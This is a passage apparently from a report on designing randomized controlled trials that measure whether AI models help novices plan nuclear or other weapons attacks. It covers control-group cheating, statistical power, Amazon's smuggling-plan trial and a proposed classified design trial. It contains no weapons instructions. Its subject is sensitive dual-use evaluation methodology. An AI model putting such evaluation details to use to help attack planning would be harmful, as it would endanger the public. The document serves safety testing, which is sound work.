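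The usual remedy is for the developer to keep a fixed copy of the model available until the trial ends. This makes the researchers depend on the company whose product they are testing. They could instead run a model on their own computers, but it might be weaker than the best commercial ones.

Using a fixed copy of the model also doesn't stop the result from going out of date. Researchers can rerun an exam on a new model in a day, but they have to recruit new participants to run another trial.

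Control groups can also get hold of AI. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, in which patients who don't receive the drug usually have no other way to get it. Paskov and colleagues list precautions including restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups. Some researchers also offer an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to cheating without penalty.

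The researchers then have to decide what to do with the people who cheated. Some interviewees suggested removing them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which turns general standards for experiments into 33 guidelines for AI trials, recommends that the main analysis keep everyone in their assigned group. That is the better rule, because the people who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who are stuck, and removing them would make the control group look more able than it was. Keeping them also makes the uplift look smaller, but researchers who know how many people cheated can estimate by how much.

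### Participants who are not attackers

Some people get much more out of a chatbot than others. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed six months later.

A trial's average result can understate how much AI helps people who use it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has a 5% chance of success without AI. With AI, the chance rises to 25% for the quarter of the group who know how to use a model well and stays at 5% for the rest. The group's average is then 10%, so the measured uplift is 5 percentage points, although an attacker who had taken the time to practise would gain 20.

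Researchers can measure people's experience with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups, as Amazon tried to do, or they can give everyone some training in using AI. The better choice depends on the question, because a trial of untrained people estimates what a model does for the public now, while a trial of trained people comes closer to estimating what it might do in a few years. One interviewee complained that safety studies often confuse the two.

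Motivation is harder to address. A volunteer can go home when a task becomes tedious, whereas a determined attacker may work at it for years. Amazon gave each participant about a page on an imaginary attacker's life and beliefs, but reading about the attacker's goals can't make a student share them. Larger payments might make volunteers try harder, though they would also give the control group more reason to cheat.

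Determination could raise or lower the uplift. A persistent person might find without AI what a volunteer finds only with it, which would make the real uplift smaller. But persistence might also help an AI user get past mistakes that make a volunteer give up. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy in this area often depends on rare behaviour rather than average effects, so researchers should at least report the best participants' results alongside the mean.

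Participants also know whether they have AI, and that can affect how hard they try. The guidelines suggest giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the control group. This removes differences in layout, but people in the control group can still be disappointed that they don't have AI.

### Missing steps and missing details

Researchers have to restrict the task to make a trial possible. As one interviewee put it, finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others. It also doesn't rule out uplift in the steps before and after the part the trial covers.

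The interviewees' main remedy is a shared library of tasks, which would spread the cost of developing good ones. One interviewee suggested asking specialists and decision-makers before the trial how well each task represents the real one, and recording what they think different results would imply. This would make it harder to dismiss a task after seeing an unwelcome result. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that a shared library may lead everyone to measure what is easy to measure.

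The guidelines' advice on statistics seems wrong for safety trials. They recommend treating a new claim about AI's effect as established only if a difference at least as large would appear by chance less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. This reduces false alarms, which makes sense for a company deciding whether to buy a chatbot for its staff, but in a trial of a dangerous capability, missing a real effect is the worse error. With the stricter threshold, the chance that a trial like the one in Boston would detect a real doubling falls from about 28% to about 8%.

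Finally, researchers withhold details for safety, which makes their work hard to repeat. Some of these details would be harmless to publish. For example, one interviewee said that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Other withheld details are the ones that matter most, such as GAO's prompts, without which nobody can reproduce its results.

The guidelines divide openness into four levels:

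1. Researchers disclose what they did.
2. They share their data and materials.
3. An independent party checks that the claims about the first two levels are true.
4. Others repeat the analysis or the trial.

For dangerous subjects, the third level is the most useful, because an auditor can see material that the public can't. The Boston trial partly reached this level. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began, and an advisory board that included national security experts assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The researchers registered their statistical analysis plan after the trial had started, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

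The guidelines themselves are untested. Their authors say that nobody has yet checked whether following them leads to better research.

### What Amazon's nuclear trial measured

Amazon required no scientific training for the nuclear part and excluded anyone who had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. The researchers reasoned that introductory courses teach little about weapons and that no ordinary course covers smuggling fissile material. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 to spend.

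Forty-six people used the AI model from the start. Another 89 planned with only a search engine, and 45 of them came back for a second, four-hour session to revise their plans with the model. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime rated each plan. Facilitators deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me" to hide which plans involved AI.

The raters judged each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. Few other trials have collected these conditional probabilities, which are needed to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

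*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports no "material uplift" for the nuclear task, but it defines the term strictly. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the rating scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. For at least one of the four weapon types tested, these two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions. Under this rule, a model that helped people write much better plans from scratch but didn't help them revise would count as giving no material uplift, even though a beginner would probably use it to plan from scratch.

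Nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement in the revised plans could have come from the extra four hours.

The more pessimistic of the two expert panels gave the AI-assisted nuclear plans an average 8% chance of success. The researchers compared that estimate with a historical benchmark of 17%, based on the 4 of 23 known thefts or similar losses in which authorities had not recovered the material. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark runs from about 5% to 39%. The true rate could also be higher if some thefts were never discovered.

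The trial is still useful because it covers getting the material, which almost every other test on nuclear weapons assumes the builder already has. It gives some evidence that this model did not greatly improve a beginner's plan after a few hours' work. Nobody carried out a plan, so the trial did not test whether one would succeed when the builder had to deal with guards, sellers or the police.

### A possible trial of design and construction

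Nobody has published a plan for a controlled trial of the remaining steps, so this proposal is based on the earlier cases. The trial would have two stages, because most of the work can be done with harmless tasks and only a small part needs secrets.

In the first stage, participants would do the harmless tasks a partial test could use, such as reactor physics problems and fault-finding, plus one that tests manual skill, such as making an ordinary machine part very precisely. At least one task should require participants to work out what they need to know, because both the Livermore designers and the novices in Boston had trouble asking for the right help.

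The organisers would first have to check that the tasks measure skill specific to weapons work. They could give the tasks to experienced weapons staff and to equally qualified physicists from other fields. If the weapons staff did no better, the tasks would probably be measuring general ability.

The trial would recruit people at all three levels of skill, from no technical training to a research doctorate. Within each level, the organisers would assign people at random to one of three groups:

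- a library only
- the same library and an AI model
- the same library and a human specialist who answers written questions, as the Livermore staff did

The third group would make the AI result easier to judge, because it is easier to understand that an AI model helps half as much as a specialist than that it raises a score by six points. The AI model should also do the tasks alone where it can, to show how much the people add.

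The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference in average scores worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. At the usual 5% threshold, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, *z*₂ is 0.84. The guidelines suggest planning for a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. With 0.4, each group needs about 99 people. At the stricter 0.5% threshold it needs about 167.

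If 198 people, split into two groups, each worked for four weeks, the trial would take about 16.5 person-years, not much more than the Boston trial at full attendance. Adding the specialist group would increase this by half. Testing whether AI helps people with doctorates more than beginners would take about four times as many people by the guidelines' rule of thumb, or 66 person-years for the two main groups.

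The second stage would take place on secure premises. A few people with doctorates would attempt a design on paper, and weapon designers with clearances would judge the results without knowing who had used AI. The judges should come from a different laboratory from the one running the trial and should set a numerical pass mark beforehand, neither of which was the case at Livermore.

Holding a test on secure premises would solve two problems with ordinary trials. The AI model would have to run on isolated computers, so nobody could update it halfway through, and participants would have no access to outside networks, so they couldn't consult another chatbot. But a model cut off from the internet may be less useful than the version an attacker would have.

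### What secrecy law would make difficult

Any credible design would be Restricted Data, so the second stage could use only people who can pass a government background check, and a would-be bomb-builder might not pass one.

Transcripts of conversations with the AI model would probably be secret too, so staff at the AI company would need security clearances to read them. The company might learn that its model had given dangerous help but not which answers to fix.

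Each success would also leave one more person who knows how to design a nuclear weapon. That person would keep the knowledge after the test, although the law could punish them for sharing it. Livermore's experiment produced three such people, if the laboratory's verdict was right. A classified trial with 99 people in each group might produce dozens.

The second stage should therefore be as small as possible and test only whether people who do well on the harmless tasks also do well on the real one. Even this would be hard to establish with twelve participants, because the correlation between the two scores would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. If only people with doctorates took part, the results would also provide little evidence about whether the harmless tasks predict how beginners would do on the real one.

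According to the National Security Archive (2025), even State Department officials needed clearances for weapons information to attend the Livermore briefing. The organisers of a new trial could avoid some of this secrecy by agreeing before it starts which facts will be public. Publishing the number of participants, their training, the hours they worked and the help they had should reveal nothing about weapons, and an outside auditor with a clearance could confirm these details.

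To avoid showing attackers which model to use, the organisers could withhold the success rates and publish only whether the uplift exceeded a limit set in advance. But then readers couldn't tell a model just below the limit from one that gave no help.
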